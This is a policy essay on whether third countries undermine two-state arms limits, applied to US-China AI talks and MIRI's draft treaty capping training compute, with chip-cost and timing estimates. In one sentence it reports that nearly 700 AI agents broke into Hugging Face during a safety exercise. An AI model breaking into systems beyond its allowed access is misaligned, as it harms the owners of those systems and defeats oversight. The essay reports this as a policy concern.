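Outside observers also misjudge whether a third state is the reason for a government's behaviour. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Many analysts later thought that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on captured recordings and other evidence, argue that he feared inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The same security office guarded him and hid the weapons programmes, so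 inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected.

The cases in the table are also biased, because most were chosen for involving a prominent outside state. They leave out most rivals that never negotiated and any limits that survived without anyone worrying about a third state. They can show how an outside state might break a limit, but not how often this happens.

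The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) found little arms racing among the United States, Russia and China up to that point, and concluded that other factors had driven many of their nuclear decisions. This weakens any claim that each state automatically responds to every new weapon a rival builds. It counts less strongly against the idea that room under a limit matters, since for most of that time China's arsenal had been too small to require a response.

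The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider essential to their political goals. If that is right, India and Pakistan would probably have failed to agree even without China. Rivals did give up a whole class of modern missiles under the INF Treaty, but Moscow had other weapons for the same targets and was trying to end the Cold War. The treaty is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it expected the rivalry to continue and had no substitute.

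## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and whom each is building against

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. They had not agreed to limit either country's computing power or the capabilities of its AI systems, so there was not yet a limit for a third state to undermine. The evidence suggests that each is competing mainly with the other and that no third country is close to either in AI, so neither seems to have an outside rival to worry about, as India does with China.

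### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said both countries should develop military AI prudently. Each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting. Neither account defined human control or offered a way to verify it.

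The promise required very little change from the United States, because its 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed it to keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country can still use AI to detect an incoming attack or suggest a response, as long as a person decides whether to launch. The promise could weaken a country against a third state only if that country wanted its missiles to launch automatically after an attack had killed its leaders. Neither government has said it wants such a system, against Russia or anyone else.

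### The dialogue and the incident channel

Biden's officials held one round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "nonstate actors" from getting hold of AI models, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). He meant groups that might use AI to make cyber or biological weapons, not other countries. Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear such groups, much as the superpowers both feared the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Bessent later suggested that the talks could also cover uncontrollable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their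 own), according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due "by November 2026", according to its fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes both commitments.

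The governments' accounts of the agreement differed on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and China still calls it artificial intelligence.

They also disagree about what the talks should lead to, which matters more for third states. A Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue a pathway to global governance of AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's approach would give other countries a say in the rules, while the American one would leave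 them out. Washington has not proposed binding limits for just itself and China either.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested several possible triggers:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. This had already happened in the United States, where nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.
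- Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said that an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo pointed out that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about an accident it does not know about. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

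Like the notification agreements between India and Pakistan, the channel doesn't require either party to give up anything it might need against an outsider. It could still give a rival useful information, because a government that reports a runaway AI agent also reveals what its companies' systems can do and how poorly the companies control them. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

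### What came of the November exchange

Yonhap interpreted the exchange due by November as the leaders' next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, so by that interpretation the exchange took place on time. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but neither leader announced anything that specific.

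Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both statements.

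The difference could be large. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the second might allow AI to choose every target once a general had approved the operation. No official text settles the question, because the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

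Trump also announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the day he met Xi, he had rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He later said he would accept reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

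| Date | What the two countries agreed | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's account of the meeting |
| May 2026 | The two governments will hold talks on AI | Statement by China's foreign ministry |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | White House fact sheet and Chinese list of outcomes |
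| November 2026 | Humans stay involved in military decisions that AI makes, or at least in major operations | Bessent's interview |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", with no content yet | Trump's remarks to reporters |

None of these agreements sets a ceiling, so neither country has had to consider whether a ceiling would leave it strong enough against a third state. The promise on military decisions comes closest to raising this problem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries. If a third state let its weapons act without waiting for human approval, a country that kept its promise to the other might react too slowly. But the promise is so loosely worded that either government could probably interpret it to allow whatever it thought it needed.

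Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now. His reason is that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This explanation does not involve a third country.

### Whom the United States is racing

American leaders nearly always name China as their rival in AI. Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he told reporters that the United States was first and China second, and suggested that no other country was close. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Bessent, who said "We must stay ahead" and called American AI companies the best defence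 against dangerous Chinese models.

The official goal is broader. In January 2025 Trump signed an order that made it US policy to sustain the country's "global AI dominance", and the government's AI plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. This goal means staying ahead of every country, which the United States can do by staying ahead of whoever is second. As long as that is China, the rule of the more demanding rival applies again, and progress by Russia or Japan does not increase the effort the United States needs to make.

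American leaders' statements are weak evidence of whom the United States is building AI against, because the Chinese threat is also a convenient argument against regulation. Trump has long said that regulating AI would help China take the lead, and American AI companies have used the same argument against rules they dislike. India's spending on long-range missiles showed whom it was arming against better than its speeches did. Spending on data centres doesn't show this, because the United States could use the same computers to compete with any country.

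Export controls are more informative because they cost American companies sales, so commercial interest alone can't explain them. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

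The administration is divided, though. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has wanted a harder line. Trump has said he could accept selling China no chips, but worries that China would then make its own.

Russia is the most plausible third state for the United States, since it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. No Russian company has trained a model that rivals the best American or Chinese ones, even though Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Sanctions have also made advanced chips hard for Russia to buy. Russia's military use of AI is a more realistic worry. A drone can recognise a tank with a far smaller model than the most advanced chatbots use, so the United States could prepare for Russian drones without training larger models. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand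 its use of AI and drones, and Russia alone could be reason enough for a government to want one. Russia might therefore affect how much the United States spends on military AI, but there is little sign that it affects the size of the largest American training runs.

### Whom China is racing

China is less explicit about its rival. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and compared China's progress with that of developed countries in general. In May 2026 Guo described China and the United States as the "two leading AI powers", which suggests that Beijing regards the United States as its equal.

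American controls have given China a more specific reason to build its own industry. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators agree that further curbs will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to develop its own chips, which he thinks are many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting worse chips now so that it will depend less on the United States later. But he has an interest in portraying the controls as a success, and Chinese companies may also hesitate to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

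India is an obvious candidate for a third state because of its border dispute with China, but, as with nuclear weapons, it has much more reason to watch China than China has to watch India. In 2024 the Indian government approved only about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme over five years. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. A government budget and a corporate plan are not directly comparable, but that does not explain a gap of 400 to one.

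Japan and other American allies might matter to China if it counts them together with the United States, as Moscow counted British and French missiles. China also has a bitter history with Japan, but if it tries to match the United States in AI, it will be far ahead of Japan anyway. Because Russia is now a partner, Beijing would have diplomatic reasons to hide any worry about Russian AI, as it would with Russian nuclear weapons. But China has much less reason to worry about Russia's AI than about its large nuclear arsenal, because Russia is weak in AI.

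China therefore seems not to have India's problem in AI. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would bind the two countries at the top of the strategic chain, which are each other's main rivals. Pakistan's offer would have bound the two at the bottom and left out China, the country India feared most in the long run.

### Whether governments decide the scale at all

So far, this comparison has assumed that a government decides how large its country's AI effort should be. Governments do decide the size of their nuclear arsenals, but American AI companies build data centres with private money because they expect to profit and fear losing customers to one another. If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI would still have to compete with Google and Anthropic, and it might not cancel many data centres.

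Governments still have some influence over how much companies build. The US administration promotes data centres and has resisted regulation. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would affect where they build and perhaps how much. China's government has more control over its companies, but Alibaba and DeepSeek also compete for users at home. Rivalry with China probably explains Washington's refusal to slow its companies better than it explains why those companies spend so much.

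Third countries matter to this competition as customers. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States and China may both want more computing power to serve such countries, but that does not mean either is arming against them. Under a limit, both could lose business to companies from third countries, which gives them a commercial reason to care about outsiders that pose no military threat.

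AI also has no requirement that sets how much a country must build, like the 200 warheads India needed against China in the invented example. Trump's view that "whoever wins SI wins" implies no such number, since any amount is too little if the rival has more. Neither government has published an estimate of how much computing power would be enough. It is therefore hard to say how much room a given limit would leave, even with only one serious rival.

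### How far behind the other countries are

One measure of other countries' AI capacity is how much computing power they host. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify, about 75% was in the United States, 15% in China, and 10% in all other countries combined.

These shares also indicate how much China needs to worry about America's allies. If China counted every computer outside the two countries as American, the total it faced would rise from 75% to 85%, an increase of about an eighth. The real increase would be smaller because many of those countries are not American allies. Moscow faced a larger relative increase in 1972, when counting British and French launchers would have raised the total on American missile submarines by more than a fifth.

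The estimate is rough because Epoch's data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, Chinese companies reveal little about theirs, and companies have added a lot of computing power since early 2025. But the leaders are far enough ahead of everyone else that moderate errors would not change the ranking of the top two.

Another measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from California's law on advanced AI. The closest cases it discusses are Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. By third-party estimates, neither had trained a model that reached the threshold by 30 July 2026.

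The other eighteen jurisdictions add less evidence than they seem to, because Schwab and colleagues sampled only places without such a developer. The threshold is also fixed, so a company that crossed it in 2027 would have reached a level American companies passed in 2025 and might still be well behind them.

In one respect the threshold exaggerates how far behind the others are. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

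6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of the Californian threshold, yet the model performed almost as well as the leading American models of the time. A French or Canadian company could do something similar. But American companies can use the same efficient methods with far more computing power, so efficiency may help an outsider catch up with last year's models more than with this year's.

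### What these measures miss

The location of computers is a poor measure of who uses them. The United States issued its rules of 16 November because Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, so China's 15% understates what its companies can use. A company in Paris or Tokyo can also rent from American firms. But the government that controls rented computing power can cut off access, and Washington has just shown it is willing to do this to a rival. An outsider that wanted to overtake the United States would therefore be unwise to rely on American data centres.

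The Gulf states pose the opposite problem. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A tally by location would count the campus's computers as Emirati, even though American companies would use many of them. If Trump enforces his ban on building abroad, projects like this may shrink or stop.

Openly released models are a larger gap in the figures. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the values of its parameters), anyone with suitable computers can download, run and adapt it. DeepSeek has done this with its main models. A country that has never trained a model using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations can therefore have a capable AI system within days, and the developer cannot take it back. This does not put it ahead of the country that trained the model, since to get a better model it has to wait for the next release or pay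 to train its own.

Assigning AI developers to countries by headquarters can also be misleading. Schwab and colleagues do this, so they would count Google DeepMind's models as American even though the laboratory is based in London. Britain has many people who know how to train the most advanced models, but no British-owned company that does so. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands has a leading AI developer, but the United States and China both depend on them, directly or indirectly.

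Most of these places would have few legal means to restrain a developer that reached the frontier. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none legally required the developer of a general-purpose model to have it evaluated. Mistral would therefore face more domestic obligations than a new developer in most of the other jurisdictions.

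## A US–China limit on AI development and the countries outside it

Neither the US nor China has proposed a cap on AI training, but in November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published the full text of a treaty that would impose one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this might take decades and accept that neither government was worried enough to sign when they wrote. But their draft is detailed enough to show where countries outside a US–China agreement would cause problems.

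### What the draft would limit

The main limit is on training compute.

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² operations, up to those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
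| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one cluster | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
| Running models that already exist | Allowed |

Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it. Training DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the cap, and between 50 and 100 models exceeded it by mid-2025. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

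Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster larger than this, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or AI chips more efficient, because better methods would let a developer do more within the cap.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. Both would have to agree to every decision, including amendments, and other members would have no vote on amendments. A technical body would track chips and check training runs day to day, and would pass everything it learned to both governments. The Council could admit more countries later.

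Although the US and China would be in charge, Scher and colleagues want the limit to apply everywhere. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to a country that had not joined. Companies from that country could still rent monitored computing power in member countries. If there were credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression.

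The United States and China could raise the cap only by mutual agreement. Neither could train larger models on its own in response to an outsider, whereas the naval escalator clauses would have allowed that kind of unilateral response.

### The estimate of "a couple of years"

Scher and colleagues insist on global enforcement because they doubt that a two-country limit would last. If the United States stopped alone, they write, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years".

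They cite only a page of country comparisons from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and show no calculation. Their figure is best read as a rough guess at how far other countries lag now. A country that caught up with today's best models would still not have superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer building it would take.

An agreement would change how far other countries lag behind the United States and China. Those countries now learn from American and Chinese research, build on models that companies in both countries release, and buy American-designed chips. If all of that stopped, they would probably progress more slowly.

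Countries outside a US–China limit might gain researchers from it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. A ban would put many of them out of work, and another country could hire a small group of them and save years of trial and error. Their draft agreement would let inspectors monitor where such people work. They also point to a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

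### Needing more, or being overtaken

An outside state can make a two-state limit fail in two ways. It may already be so strong that one party needs more than the limit allows, which was India's difficulty with Pakistan's offer. This problem usually becomes clear before anyone signs. Or the outside state may be weak at first and catch up while the parties hold back. American officials feared in 2020 that China would do this.

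An outside country that is catching up eventually creates a sizing problem, because once it passes the limit, the United States and China may need more than the limit allows. Until then, they have time to bring that country into the agreement, obstruct its progress or leave the agreement themselves.

A US–China limit on AI would risk letting other countries catch up. No third country is close to either of them in AI, so when the cap took effect, both would still have everything they needed against an outsider. Both could keep running models far stronger than any a developer could train from scratch with 10²⁴ operations using 2025 methods. The cap would hardly affect drones and similar weapons, which need only small models.

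The cap would make it easier for outsiders to catch up by removing the leaders' main advantage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that when everyone can use the same improved methods, developers with the most computing power tend to stay ahead. Under a cap, American and Chinese companies could no longer use most of their computing power for training, while an outsider could use all of its own.

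### How many chips an outsider would need

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and Scher and Thiergart give 40% as an example of how much of that speed a training run achieves. That leaves about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, so:

training time in seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

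With 1,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29 days. The prices below assume that each chip costs the same as in a set of 16, and exclude buildings, power and staff.

| Training run | H100 chips | Time | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 16 | 18 days | $0.5 million |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 29 days | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 | 290 days | $310 million |
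| 10²⁷ operations | 100,000 | 290 days | $3.1 billion |

Scher and colleagues assume a faster, less precise number format and 50% use, which would make all of these times about 60% shorter.

Many governments and companies could spend $31 million on chips for one project, but few would spend $3 billion. If India spent its national AI programme's entire $1.25 billion budget on chips at about $31,000 each, it could buy about 40,000. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours, but would need about two years to perform 10²⁷.

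The stricter a cap on AI development is, the more outside countries can reach it, much as a lower ceiling on nuclear arsenals makes more third states matter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that by 2030 the largest training run might use 2 × 10²⁹ operations and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Almost no country outside the agreement could reach a cap at that level, but it would hardly restrain the United States or China.

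An outsider that reached the cap by training a model with 10²⁴ operations would still be well behind the models that the two leaders had kept. American companies passed 10²⁶ in 2025, and an outsider with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to match that. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is a year. Building the data centre and then training the model would therefore take roughly 14 to 22 months.

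That is close to MIRI's figure of a couple of years, but the match may be partly coincidental. My calculation assumes that the outsider can get the chips and knows how to use them, and the newest American models have probably used much more than 10²⁶ operations.

A small project would also be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

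### What better algorithms would change

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. Scher and Thiergart point out that, at that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

Progress may be much faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, so his support for the treaty's approach is not independent, but the estimates come from several studies. The table shows how much the estimates matter. Its middle rate is only for comparison.

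| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ operations could match after two years | Time until 10²⁴ does the work of 10²⁷ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ | 3 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 years |

An outsider with 1,000 chips would need more than six years at the slowest rate, and less than two at the fastest, to do what now takes 100,000 chips most of a year.

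The parties could lower the cap to keep pace, but even at the slowest rate it would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years to prevent the same capabilities. Sixteen chips can do that much training in about three weeks. The parties would then have to monitor very small clusters at home, and almost any country could exceed the limit.

Leading developers in the United States and China do most of the research behind these gains. If both countries enforced the draft's research ban, outsiders would have to make many of the discoveries themselves, so the ban would slow them as well as members unless the researchers moved abroad. A lucky breakthrough would still be possible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at the slowest rate.

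Improvements in distributed training would also help an outsider. This method divides a training run among data centres in different places, so a country could combine many small clusters that foreign intelligence agencies might miss. Barnett notes that companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on how to do it efficiently.

### Bringing in the countries that make the chips

Scher and colleagues believe Washington and Beijing could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join their agreement. Members would keep their access to AI chips and might receive security guarantees, while countries that refused could face sanctions. Belfield had made a similar proposal in 2024, under which only countries that accepted international safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

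The strongest point in favour of this plan is that few companies make the necessary equipment. According to Belfield, each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A country outside the agreement that lost access to these companies could not easily build a replacement industry.

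But most of these companies are outside the United States and China. Besides the Dutch company ASML, they include TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply important equipment and chemicals. The United States and China would therefore need at least four other governments to cooperate to keep chips from countries outside the agreement.

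Taiwan would be the most difficult case. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear power arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its reactors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Under MIRI's draft, however, Beijing would share control of the inspecting body, and the Council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. This would give a government that claims Taiwan's territory a say over Taiwan's most important industry.

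The Netherlands and Japan have less to fear from Beijing, but they would give up more than they have so far. In 2023 both restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment at American urging, mainly to hold China back. Under the draft, even a sale of this equipment between two members would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, so China could stop the Dutch company ASML from supplying a factory in Japan. Both governments might still agree, since they depend on the United States for their defence and would want to keep their access to chips. But they would have good reason to ask for seats on the Council, and each new Council member would gain a veto.

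China is a weak point too, because it has its own growing chip industry. If China left the agreement or helped a friendly outsider, control over TSMC and ASML would no longer be enough.

### Chips and models that are already abroad

Cutting off new chips would not remove those that outsiders already have. Barnett argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than outsiders' small share of the world's AI chips, since a country needs only enough for one large training run. He reports that the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they leave few records.

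Negotiations could make this worse, because a government that expected a ban could buy chips while they were still on sale and keep them in military facilities closed to inspectors. The longer the talks lasted, the more it could buy. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a cut-off would eventually reduce the stockpile, but a country outside the agreement may have enough time before then to develop the AI that the agreement restricts.

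Openly released models would save a country outside the agreement much of the work. Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest ones total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. No government could show that it had deleted every copy. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

An outsider could also train such a model further without the limit that binds members. With 1,000 chips, it could do 10²⁴ operations of further training in a month, ten times the total a member would be allowed on the same model. That alone would not make it the leader, since the best American models are mostly not public, but it could start with a strong model and spend its computing power improving it.

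### States that would not accept rules from two powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for a few powerful states asking all others to hold back. It has about 190 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues admit that an AI agreement would have to do better, because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

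MIRI's draft treaty would require more of its members than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Members other than the United States and China would have to let American and Chinese inspectors approve their medium-sized training runs and interview their scientists, and they would have no vote on amendments. India would find a treaty that China helped to run even harder to accept than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It might still join if it feared superintelligence enough or could not get chips any other way.

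Barnett thinks it may be getting harder to bring other countries into an agreement. His plan relies on the United States and China each persuading its own allies. The two powers will have more governments to satisfy if more countries develop advanced AI, and less influence if more countries align with neither of them. He wants governments to act early because, he says, nobody can tell in advance when the problem will become too big to reverse.

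### Stopping an outsider instead of matching it

India can deter China with missiles of its own, but Scher and colleagues do not think a country could deter others with its own superintelligence in the same way. If nobody could control superintelligence, an American one would not protect Americans from a French one and would only be a second danger. A government that believed this would have no reason to exceed the cap to match a country outside the agreement. Both it and its rival would want to stop that country instead.

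The shared fear behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked somewhat like this, but the superpowers gave up much less under that treaty than the United States and China would under MIRI's draft.

A government that expected superintelligence to obey its builder would reason the opposite way. It would not accept coming second, and would feel unsafe under any cap that a country outside the agreement might exceed. American officials who talk about staying ahead seem closer to this view. Whether a two-state limit lasts might therefore depend on what both governments believe about the technology, which inspectors cannot check.

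Even if the United States and China feared superintelligence, an outsider whose models were only somewhat better than theirs would give them an ordinary military reason to train better models themselves. The outsider's models could help it break into foreign computer systems without endangering humanity. The two governments might then ask for a slightly higher cap each time the outsider improved its models.

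Stopping an outsider could also mean using force. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the earlier computer attack on its uranium centrifuges. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but Russia and India do, so threatening to bomb a data centre in either country would be far more dangerous and therefore less believable. Sanctions can fail too, since North Korea built its bomb despite years of them.

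Some of the countries most likely to stay outside the agreement are friendly with the United States or China. France has both nuclear weapons and one of the more advanced AI companies outside those two countries, and it is hard to imagine the United States attacking it. China might suspect the United States of letting an ally continue the work that American companies had stopped. The United States could suspect China of doing the same with Russia. The draft forbids members to fund, host or assist banned research abroad, but a surprise inspection of a member needs the Council's unanimous approval. Either power could therefore block an inspection of itself or of an ally that had joined.

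### How a party could leave

A party to MIRI's draft could withdraw with 12 months' notice, on the same ground as in the ABM Treaty and New START. But leaving would be much harder than leaving those treaties, because the country would first have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

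Under these terms, a country that withdraws must surrender its chips, so it could not keep up with an outsider by leaving. Scher and colleagues intend this, since they do not want anyone to keep up. But if the United States or China no longer trusted the agreement, it would probably break it rather than surrender its chips in order to leave.

Finke recommends letting parties withdraw from an agreement on four months' notice. He imagines an agreement among China and the NATO countries, and a weaker outsider that buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre. The signatories should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead, and the fastest such construction took about four months. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, roughly 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

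Finke assumes a limit about as large as one data centre's share of a leading training run, and his notice period suits a limit of that size. Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ and the outsider has 100,000 chips. It finishes its data centre after four months and its training about 290 days later. Under Finke's notice period, a party that gave notice on the first day could start training when the outsider did. Under MIRI's notice period of a year, even a party that kept its chips would start less than seven weeks before the outsider finished, and would need more than six times as many chips as the outsider to finish first.

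With a cap of 10²⁴, four months is too long, because an outsider with 1,000 chips in an existing data centre could pass the limit in 29 days. Finke acknowledges that construction could be faster if the restricted data centres were smaller. His calculation also depends on the parties noticing the project at the start. They could protect themselves better by watching chip purchases, since an outsider may take longer to collect the chips than to install them.

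Finke includes a withdrawal clause mainly because he assumes that some country outside the agreement has a realistic chance of developing advanced AI. If there were no such country, he would leave the clause out, since states have disputed withdrawals from other treaties. He also suggests that a party without a withdrawal clause might cite an outsider's rise as a fundamental change of circumstances to justify leaving. That argument would be weak under an agreement like MIRI's, because its several articles on countries that do not join show that the parties foresaw the problem.

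His other safeguard is a five-year limit, after which the parties could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A short term gives an outsider less time to catch up. But five years of progress at the slowest estimated rate would still make each training run about 240 times more effective, and companies that expected the agreement to end could spend the last year preparing to race.

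### Doubts about making the agreement at all

Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely would see little reason to accept these risks. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and hurt the industry. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

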